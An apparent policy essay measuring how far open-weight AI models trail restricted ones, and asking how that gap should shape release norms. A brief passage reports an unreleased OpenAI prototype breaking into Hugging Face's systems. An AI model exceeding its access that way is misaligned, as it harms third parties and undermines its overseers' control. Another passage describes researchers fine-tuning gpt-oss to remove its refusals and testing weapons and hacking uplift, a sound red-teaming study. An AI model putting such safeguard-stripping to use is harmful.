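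CAISI's results only partly fit this. In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench. "Parity in coding" may therefore hold only on familiar tests. For visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test with questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

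Researchers have studied cybersecurity most closely. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI then ran the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

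The lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for most of 2025. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or long-term planning. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

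In October 2026 Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which scored GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Closed models had reached the same score 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is about twice Raschka's general figure, but the two estimates also compare different models. Barry used GLM-5.3 as the leading open model, while Raschka used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out three weeks after Barry's article. Raschka also counted only proprietary models that the public could use, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview. The public waited two months for a model of that class, so this choice alone can change the estimated lag by two months.

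Other tests of GLM-5.3 point to a shorter lag than Barry's. CAISI estimated about four months. Fasano and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview suggests a similar lag, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. It is also unclear whether open models lag more in cybersecurity than in other areas, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cybersecurity but six overall.

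### Budgets and hardware

A model's score also depends on how much text it may generate while working on a problem. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study, based on 291 hacking tasks, in which open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens per task, and tasks of 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. The length of task that models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so raising the limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is more than the gap between open and closed models.

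Most evaluators give every model the same number of tokens. This favours expensive models, because many users have a fixed budget in money, not tokens. In AISI's network test, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra attempts help when a model fails by bad luck, but much less when it keeps getting stuck at the same step.

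The gap between open and closed models is wider for an organization, such as a hospital, that runs a model on its own limited hardware. Mozilla compared hosted open models with hosted closed ones and found the best open model 3 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

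## How delayed and undisclosed models distort the comparison

Every estimate of the open–closed gap compares only models that evaluators knew about and could test. Liang and colleagues warned that HELM's comparison could mislead because developers might disclose some models after a long delay or never, and because HELM had not yet evaluated some strong models that were already publicly known.

### Three kinds of missing model

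An undisclosed model is one that nobody outside its developer knows about. The gap depends only on the best model on each side, so an undisclosed model distorts the comparison only if it is better than every known restricted model, which makes the measured gap too small. Liang and colleagues thought some undisclosed models might already power important products in 2022, and asked how anyone could benchmark a model without knowing it existed.

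A delayed model becomes public some time after its developer finished it. This distorts the gap in months even after the release, because evaluators still treat the release date as the date when restricted models reached that level. The gap looks too small if developers of restricted models wait longer than developers of open ones, and too large if they wait less.

Leaving out a known model can bias the measured gap between restricted and open models in either direction. Without PaLM and Gopher, HELM probably underestimated restricted models. But it also lacked Flan-T5, Tk-Instruct and BLOOMZ, instruction-tuned models with public weights that came out too late to include and might have narrowed the gap. Evaluators can correct this kind of omission by testing again later if developers give them access, but to correct for undisclosed or delayed models, they need developers to disclose what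 they have and when they finished it.

### Completion dates and release dates

Suppose an open model and a restricted model are equally capable, and call the time between finishing a model and releasing it the delay. Each completion date is then the release date minus the delay, and subtracting one completion date from the other gives:

lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + delay of the restricted model − delay of the open model

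For example, a company finishes a restricted model on 1 May, gives it to vetted users on 1 July and sells it to the public on 1 September. Another developer finishes an equally capable open model on 1 November and publishes the weights on 1 December. The lag between public releases is three months, but the lag between completion dates is six, because the company waited four months to release its model to the public and the other developer waited only one.

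| From | To | Lag | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sale, 1 September | Open weights, 1 December | 3 months | How long could the public only rent this ability before anyone could own it? |
| Vetted access, 1 July | Open weights, 1 December | 5 months | How long a head start did approved users have? |
| Completion, 1 May | Completion, 1 November | 6 months | How far behind is the open developer at building such models? |
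| Completion, 1 May | Open weights, 1 December | 7 months | How long could society have had to prepare if the company had disclosed the model at once? |

A government checking whether its chip controls are slowing foreign laboratories needs the six-month figure. A security team in a vetted-access programme should plan around five months, and a volunteer maintainer outside the programme should plan around three.

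The lag between real models varies similarly with the starting date. GLM-5.3 appeared about two months after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Even the six-month figure doesn't measure the lag between completion dates, because that would also require knowing when Z.ai finished GLM-5.3.

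These figures don't measure how long a particular attacker or defender has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls that wait the substitution time, meaning how long a group needs to obtain an adequate substitute by any route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release. In Commey's model, each route has a constant rate of success, and the rates are added together. Suppose a spy agency would need four years on average to steal a model, and an equal open model will take six months on average to appear. The rates are 0.25 and 2 per year, so the agency's average wait is 1/2.25 years, or a little over five months. A small company that can't steal the model waits six months on average. Commey stresses that nobody has measured these times for real attackers or defenders, and that the lag between release dates can't be used in their place.

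### Why the public record gives a lower bound

Evaluators can in principle find every open-weight model, because these are public by definition, but they know only about the restricted models that developers have disclosed. The best restricted model is therefore at least as capable as the best disclosed one, so the true capability gap between restricted and open-weight models is at least as large as the measured gap.

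On the index that Raschka used in December 2026, the best open-weight model scored 337 and the best public restricted model scored 368, a gap of 31 points. An unannounced model inside a company could make the true gap larger but not smaller. If that model would score 390, the true gap would be 53 points, and if it would score 350, the gap would still be 31. The gap in months can't be smaller either, because the first model to reach 337 points inside any company did so no later than the first one on sale.

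Open developers have unpublished models too, and Moonshot may well be working on a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro. But until Moonshot publishes the weights, that successor is a restricted model, so it can only raise the best capability among restricted models. The lower bound therefore holds for the gap between the best model anyone can download and the best model that exists, but not for a comparison between companies. If Moonshot kept finished models to itself for longer than Anthropic did, the lag between their completion dates would be shorter than the lag between their releases.

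The bound also depends on the scores being accurate. If evaluators got weaker performance from an open model than a skilled user would, the measured gap could exceed the true one.

### Delays on record

When HELM appeared in November 2022, two stronger models had not yet been released. The best model it evaluated was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August but did not release it until March 2023.

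Anthropic had also finished the first Claude that summer. TIME reports that the team was in awe of the model, but Dario Amodei held it back for more safety testing because he feared setting off a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic started selling Claude in March 2023. HELM included only an older Anthropic model from December 2021. Its comparison was fair for the models it tested, but it probably understated considerably how far the best existing models were ahead of the open ones.

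| Model | First known date | Wider release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announced in February 2019 | Weights published in November 2019 | 264 days |
| First Claude | Finished in summer 2022 | On sale in March 2023 | Roughly half a year or more |
| GPT-4 | Finished in August 2022 | On sale in March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | Day of announcement | Weights published the same day | None |
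| Kimi K3 | On sale on 16 July 2026 | Weights published on 27 July 2026 | 11 days |

The table measures the delays for Claude and GPT-4 from the end of training, but measures the others from an announcement or a first sale. Meta must have finished Llama 3.1 some time before announcing it, so its true delay was longer than zero. Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and the day a particular kind of user could run it. That last date can be much later than the publication of weights for a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 AI chips. The formula also needs the completion date, which isn't on Commey's list.

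Kimi K3 was available only through an API for eleven days before its weights were released. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that it made headlines for matching the best American systems the week before anyone could download it. An analyst who dates the model from its API release will report a lag eleven days shorter than one who dates it from the release of its weights. Eleven days matter little in a lag of a year, but they are more than a tenth of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December.

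Companies also use models internally before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used this way. In August 2026, Sam Altman demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before it had a release date, according to The Decoder. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also paused the model's training for just over two weeks before offering it to a limited set of users. A pause in training postpones the completion date, so it should not count toward the delay in the formula.

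### Models known only by what they did

Some models have become known without being released. In 2025, OpenAI announced a model that could solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone* reports that the model belonged to an internal research track and that GPT-5, the next product, would not have the same mathematical ability.

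A clearer case came in 2026. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It used the model to work on the remaining problems, running roughly 10,000 agents in parallel. OpenAI says the agents had an answer to one of them on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to break down in finite time.

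OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only two days earlier. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* quotes OpenAI as calling the internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Comparing open-weight models with the best model on sale that week therefore meant using a restricted model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

An unreleased OpenAI model solved more than 100 long-standing open math problems in under a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was still working to release the model responsibly. By then at least 39 days had passed since training began. A model's "completion" can be hard to date,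 since this one was already producing major results in its first weeks of training. The useful date for measuring the gap is the first day a developer could have recorded the score in question.

Mathematics provides unusually good evidence about hidden models because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. The proofs show that the lower bound was loose in mathematics in September 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how far ahead the model was in hacking or biology, the fields that matter most in arguments about release.

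The public learned of another OpenAI model only because it broke into Hugging Face's systems. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described it as a research prototype that "was never intended for public release". The company has since deactivated and encrypted it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model would have changed any estimate of the gap.

Such models may become more common. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep the models internal and a fifth expected public release. One predicted that companies would never sell their largest models, only cheaper ones distilled from them. Every public comparison would then use a weaker model than the company's best. Others thought laboratories would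 find it hard to keep models secret because companies need revenue, employees leak information, and laboratories like to boast. The sample is small, but OpenAI's behaviour in September fits both views, since it withheld the model but advertised its abilities.

### Leaked questions, changing models and unequal budgets

Even if a comparison included every model, some scores would still be wrong, partly because test questions leak into training data. Liang and colleagues collected the known cases for the models in HELM but could not tell how much the leaks affected their results, because developers had documented their data so poorly. Outsiders can rarely check for leaks, since most open-weight models, like restricted ones, still come without their training data.

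Private questions help, but *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that they make it harder for others to understand why a score changed, and that developers can still test many versions in private and report only the best result. For example, if a developer tests ten equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best score will on average be about 3 points too high. Private questions are also harder to protect when the model is hosted, because the evaluator has to send them to the model's operator, whereas an open-weight model can be run on a machine with no internet connection.

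Unannounced changes to hosted models make results hard to date as well as hard to repeat. *Clembench* (2023), a test of language models in conversational games, could report only the date of each test and whatever version information the provider supplied. If a company launches a model in January and improves it in March without announcing it, an evaluator who first tests it in May and assigns the score to the January launch will make open models look two months further behind than they are. If the unannounced change instead makes the model cheaper to run but slightly worse, the same dating mistake will make open models look closer than they are.

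A large test budget can also exaggerate an unreleased model's lead. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens in September. About 130 billion of those went into Navier–Stokes, 1,300 times the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for an attack on its simulated network. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The same number from Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $3 million through Moonshot's API. Comparing OpenAI's result with an open model's score on an ordinary benchmark would therefore confuse the model's ability with the size of the budget. The October results are better evidence of ability. OpenAI estimates that the average one took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, an amount available to a paying subscriber.

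### What disclosure would add

To account for hidden models when measuring the gap, researchers would need to know when each developer finished a frontier model, when staff and then outsiders began using it, and how it scored on a common test before release. Existing rules were not written for this purpose, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that developers have few duties to disclose internal use.

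*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes two sets of rules that address developers' internal use of models. California's law on frontier models requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose or make public.

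Even detailed quarterly reports would track the gap slowly. A model that staff started using the day after one report might not appear until the next, three months later, and the measured lag on general benchmarks is only about three to five months. The California summaries also concern risk, so a company could report that its safeguards keep the risk from an internal model low without saying how much better the model is than anything on sale.

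Grading companies on their openness doesn't account for undisclosed models either. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators and found an average score of 37. Most did not explain how or why they made their release decisions. But the index assessed each company on its flagship model, so a developer could have earned full marks while keeping a stronger model secret.

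Bommasani and colleagues report that companies often describe such information as proprietary, or claim that sharing it would weaken their market position and endanger society. Some of this is self-serving, but even a small disclosure can speed up a rival. OpenAI started its September project, which cost millions of dollars, because of a rumour that others had solved two problems, with no details of how. If a company announced that it had a model with exceptional hacking skills, competitors could likewise be encouraged to build one, and thieves could learn which weights to steal.

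These drawbacks depend on what a developer reveals, to whom and when. A completion date and one overall score reveal far less than a training recipe. OpenAI's October release included ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing power and figures on how many problems the model had attempted, without exposing the weights. Companies could also give dates and scores to a government testing institute in confidence, and the institute could publish them six months later. Rivals would learn little of use by then, while researchers could correct the historical record and see how far the lower bound usually falls below the true figure. To inform current decisions, the institute could publish only the best score among the unreleased models it had tested. With so few developers at the frontier, though, rivals might guess whose model it was.

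No one can tell from a voluntary list of models whether it is complete. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could check, since they would see which models its staff were using. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei described their main job as verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, so they would record completion dates only if asked. They also wouldn't see models that a government, or a laboratory outside the arrangement, was training in secret.

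## Should the capability of accessible models shape release norms?

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) expresses the hope that its comparison of open and restricted models will inform release norms, but goes no further. Such a comparison alone does not justify two conclusions that others may draw. A developer may conclude that it is free to publish a new model's weights because the model is no stronger than those already online, and a politician may conclude that somebody should stop open models because they are catching up.

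### Evidence, standard or permission

The most modest claim is that people should consider the capability gap between open and closed models as evidence when they set a release norm. HELM makes only this claim, which is hard to reject because a norm that ignored what people can already download would treat the first release of a dangerous capability the same as the fiftieth.

A separate claim is that a model's own access level should determine its safety standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, already works partly this way. Under the policy, publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment even if OpenAI has approved the hosted version, and testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

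Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open weights. They distinguish four groups that might misuse a model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A host can refuse access to some of them, but a developer that publishes weights gives access to all of them.

This claim about safety standards does not depend on the gap, because it would hold even if only one language model existed. But access level by itself is a poor guide to danger. A very weak open-weight model needs little testing, while a hosted model with a hundred million users may need a lot. Basing the standard on both capability and access makes more sense.

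The strongest claim is that a release is acceptable if equivalent models are already available. This rule treats measured equivalence as sufficient grounds for release, and someone can accept everything above and still reject it. Özcan and colleagues, who would tie openness to demonstrated safety, in effect reject it because they explicitly rule out precedent as a basis for the decision.

### From a measurement to a rule

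The case for tying release rules to the gap has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The gap shows what people can already obtain.
2. What a release adds depends on what people can already obtain.
3. Therefore, release rules should depend on the gap.

The opening premise is flawed because the capability people can download depends only on the best open model, while the gap also depends on the best restricted one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some index and the best restricted model scores 80. Publishing the restricted model would raise the best downloadable score by 20 points. Publishing a new model that scores 62 would raise it by two, and publishing one that scores 58 wouldn't raise it at all. A developer therefore needs to know how far its own model is from the best open one, which the 20-point gap doesn't measure.

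A single estimate of the gap also hides differences between fields. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A model could be unremarkable overall and still be the first open one to give expert help with viruses. Zhang adds that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

Developers can fix much of this by testing their own model against named alternatives in each dangerous field. Undisclosed models make the measured gap a lower bound, but they matter less here because the public can't obtain them. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, since specific comparisons show roughly what people can obtain even though the headline gap often doesn't.

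Another objection to the premise about what a release adds is that models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions three factors that scores leave out: how easy a model is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run and how often it makes things up. A model that only matches its predecessor but runs on a laptop instead of sixteen server chips makes the same ability available to many more people. A release can also change what other developers do, because they can cite it as a precedent.

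Defenders of the premise can reply that all of these effects are part of the marginal risk, so analysts should count them. That seems right, but it makes the analysis much harder, since no benchmark measures a release's influence on other companies. What people can already obtain is only one of the things that determine what a release adds.

Facts about capability do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Philosophers usually trace this point, which applies to facts in general, to David Hume. The argument that a release is acceptable because it would add little harm therefore needs a further premise, such as that developers are responsible only for the harm they add.

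People reject that premise in other settings. If a river already holds enough of a pollutant to make a town ill, few people would let a new factory discharge more of it on the grounds that nobody would notice the difference. People would ask what happens when every factory reasons this way. Still, the premise isn't absurd, because if withholding a model protects nobody, the developer deprives people of something useful only to avoid contributing to harm itself.

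The best reply to the Humean objection is that every norm combines facts with values, and that the capability gap becomes relevant once the values are specified. But people with different values will use it differently. Someone who wants to minimise harm will see a wide gap as a reason to withhold a frontier model, because publishing it would make so much more capability accessible. Someone who wants to spread power will see the same gap as a reason to publish. Someone who thinks a company should never hand out a dangerous tool, whatever others do, will ignore the gap. The argument therefore supports treating the gap as evidence, but it doesn't establish the equivalence rule.

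### Ten small steps

Suppose a norm lets developers publish any model that is at most 5% more capable than the best open-weight model available. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% better than the last, all of them comply, but together they raise the capability that anyone can download by about 63%, since 1.05^10 is 1.63. This assumes a scale on which percentages make sense, which few benchmarks provide. A developer that published the tenth model at the start would have broken the norm, but it could have evaded the norm by publishing ten successive versions a week apart.

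The norm does not limit how quickly releases follow one another. People might have time to adjust to ten steps over ten years, but not over ten weeks. Danger also need not rise smoothly with capability. If each release raises capability by 5%, and a novice cannot complete a weapon until the total rise reaches 50%, the first eight releases bring the rise to 48% and add hardly any of that danger. The ninth brings it to 55% and adds nearly all of it, although its developer took the same step as everyone else.

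One remedy is to freeze the baseline so that it doesn't move when a rival publishes a model. If the norm allowed a rise of 20% over the best open model on a fixed date, the first three developers could publish and the fourth could not. Two companies already use frozen baselines for some weapons risks. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

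A frozen baseline also attributes the effects of earlier developers' releases to the latest one. A sensible norm would require both figures, because the moving baseline measures one developer's contribution and the frozen one measures the total rise.

### Two ways for a gap to close

As before, an open model starts at 60 and a restricted one at 80. In one scenario, an open developer publishes a model that scores 78 the following year. In another, open models don't improve that year, but the company with the best restricted model finds it dangerous and withdraws it, so the best restricted model the public can use scores 62. An evaluator who counts only publicly available models will report a two-point gap in both cases.

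Another developer might then finish a model that scores 78 and consider publishing the weights. If the gap had narrowed because open models improved, the release would add nothing to the best score anyone can download. If it had narrowed because the company withdrew its model, the release would raise that score by 18 points and spread much of the ability that the company had judged too dangerous to sell. A rule that permitted release whenever the gap was narrow would allow both.

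Developers sometimes take restricted models off the market. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, the gap between public models may have narrowed for 18 days without any progress by open developers. OpenAI has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic is holding back some frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. If the measured gap shrinks in the coming months, part of the reason may be that these two companies are withholding models. It would be perverse to treat their caution as an argument for someone else to release a model, and doing so would give them less reason to be cautious.

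The right response also depends on why open models improved. If they improved by training on the outputs of closed models (distillation), for example, the companies that run those closed models could do more about it than a release norm could. Evaluators would help by publishing the scores of the leading open and closed models, not just the difference between them, along with the date and reason for any model's withdrawal.

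### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI compared the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models with existing open models before releasing the pair in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks two questions about the larger model. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach an absolute threshold, "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means being able to give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which depends on what existing ones can already do.

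Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to answer both questions by attacking the model. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it further to use a web browser and to solve problems from public and internal datasets, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

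They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what attackers might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. They also compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
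| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
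| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed completely without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. In the hacking challenges, the model managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and OpenAI published the weights.

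The comparison had flaws that partly offset each other. The team did not fine-tune the other open models, so it underestimated what attackers could do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But it used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so it may have underestimated what a determined attacker could get from gpt-oss. The baseline also changed, because two of the three rival models came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

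Because gpt-oss passed both the absolute test and the relative one, its release does not show which should prevail when they conflict.

| | Adds little to existing open models | Adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger threshold | Publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss | Publishing brings large benefits and no known severe risk |
| Above the danger threshold | The equivalence rule permits release, a fixed threshold forbids it | Withhold the weights |

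The relative and absolute tests of risk conflict when a model is dangerous but no more so than models people can already download. A developer whose next model matches GLM-5.3 at hacking could face this conflict. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any clear jump, so they think developers should consider absolute risk as well. Their warning carries some weight because they had just relied partly on a relative test to justify a release by their own company.

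### When a rival goes first

Companies have also written relative rules into their safety frameworks, mostly to deal with less careful competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to change its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

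If a rival has published its model's weights, almost any filter on a hosted model would satisfy OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival, because anyone can remove the published model's safeguards. The decision would then depend entirely on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk. In making that judgement, OpenAI could easily end up applying a version of the equivalence rule, since an attacker who finds the hosted model too strict can download the rival's.

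Clauses like this can also interact. Suppose three companies have safeguards that an expert would score 8, 5 and 2 out of 10, and each may drop to one point above the next most careful company. The company at 5 drops to 3, and the company at 8 can then drop to 4. Both have kept their promise to stay ahead, but the least careful company's score has determined the other two. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if the company applies it to the combined effect, but not if it assesses each small change separately.

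The case for such clauses is that rigid promises can backfire. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes the related point that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. Anthropic also had this flexibility before its 2026 rewrite. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

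Anthropic's current policy makes the relative argument harder to use. If the company considers the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little, it must publicly explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. GovAI thinks honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

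An appendix to the policy instead treats the gap as a reason to delay. It covers a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. This is a better use of the gap than the equivalence rule, because a developer with a long lead can wait without a rival supplying the same ability while it waits. The weakness is the requirement for clear evidence, since competitors don't have to disclose their internal models and Anthropic may rarely be sure that it is ahead.

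### Thresholds that stay put

A developer using a fixed capability threshold judges its model by what it can do, regardless of what rivals have released. OpenAI applied such a threshold on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating led to stronger safeguards but did not stop the hosted release.

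The same threshold would restrict open-weight models more. Nobody has found safeguards that reliably survive once attackers have the weights, so "release only with adequate safeguards" would in practice mean "do not release". A threshold set too low would therefore block many harmless releases.

Capability thresholds can also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. A fixed threshold would then stop careful developers from publishing models even though people could easily get similar models from careless developers. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

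Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be too dangerous at one time and acceptable at another, depending on how well society can withstand the harm. If companies that make DNA to order screened every request for dangerous sequences, for instance, a model with extensive knowledge of virology would be less of a threat. Stronger defences are a better reason to move a threshold than a rival's release, which does nothing to improve them. But resilience is much harder to measure than capability, and developers eager to publish will be tempted to overestimate it.

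### Delays and adaptation buffers

Another option is to let developers publish weights only after a restricted model has had the same capability for a set period, such as six months. By Raschka's measurements, a restricted model reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro around 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but a six-month rule would have delayed them until about 1 March 2027.

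Such a rule is easy to check, and it would space out the ten small steps unless restricted models advanced just as quickly. But it would hold back a harmless translation model for as long as a dangerous hacking model, and it would give every restricted developer six months' protection from free competitors. It also fails if the restricted model stays secret or its developer withdraws it, since outsiders would not know when the six months began or whether they should still count. Nor would it delay an open developer that reached the frontier first.

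In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner focuses more on how people use the time before widely available models catch up with frontier ones. Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Defenders have to prepare before the gap closes, so a narrow gap is bad because it leaves them less time.

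The argument rests on the difference between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed capability. Training the best model at any time takes enormous resources, so governments can keep track of who can build one. But the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly, and what once required a world-class computing cluster often requires only a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Attempts to stop the spread of a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, will therefore become more intrusive and less effective over time.

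In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm that a given amount of spread would cause. Toner's examples of this include helping operators of power grids and other essential services rework their security, building defensive software with the best models, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment.

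The buffer is the time between when people can clearly foresee an ability and when it becomes widely available. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software, and open models trail restricted ones by four months. If the hospitals start only when a restricted model displays the ability, they will finish eight months after open models have it. Open developers could delay publication by eight months, forecasters could spot the ability eight months earlier, or a shorter delay could be combined with a less advanced forecast. Toner supports both earlier forecasting and limited delays to open releases.

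Toner concedes that this may not be enough if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. It also addresses only misuse by people, and Toner is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. A norm based on readiness would also make the open developer wait for utilities, hospitals and governments to prepare, and if they never finished, the developer could never publish. A maximum delay would prevent that and give the others a reason to hurry.

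The two thought experiments separate these rules fairly clearly.

| Rule for publishing weights | Ten releases, each 5% better | Gap narrows because companies withhold models |
|---|---|---|
| The model is within 5% of the best open one | Allows all ten | No effect, since the rule ignores restricted models |
| The open–closed gap is small | Depends on how fast restricted models improve | Could allow a large and dangerous jump |
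| The model is below a fixed threshold | Stops the series at the threshold | No effect |
| A restricted equivalent is six months old | Makes each release wait for the frontier | Unclear when the six months start, or whether they count |
| Defenders are ready for the capability | Allows each release once defences match it | Gives defenders more time, if they know what is coming |

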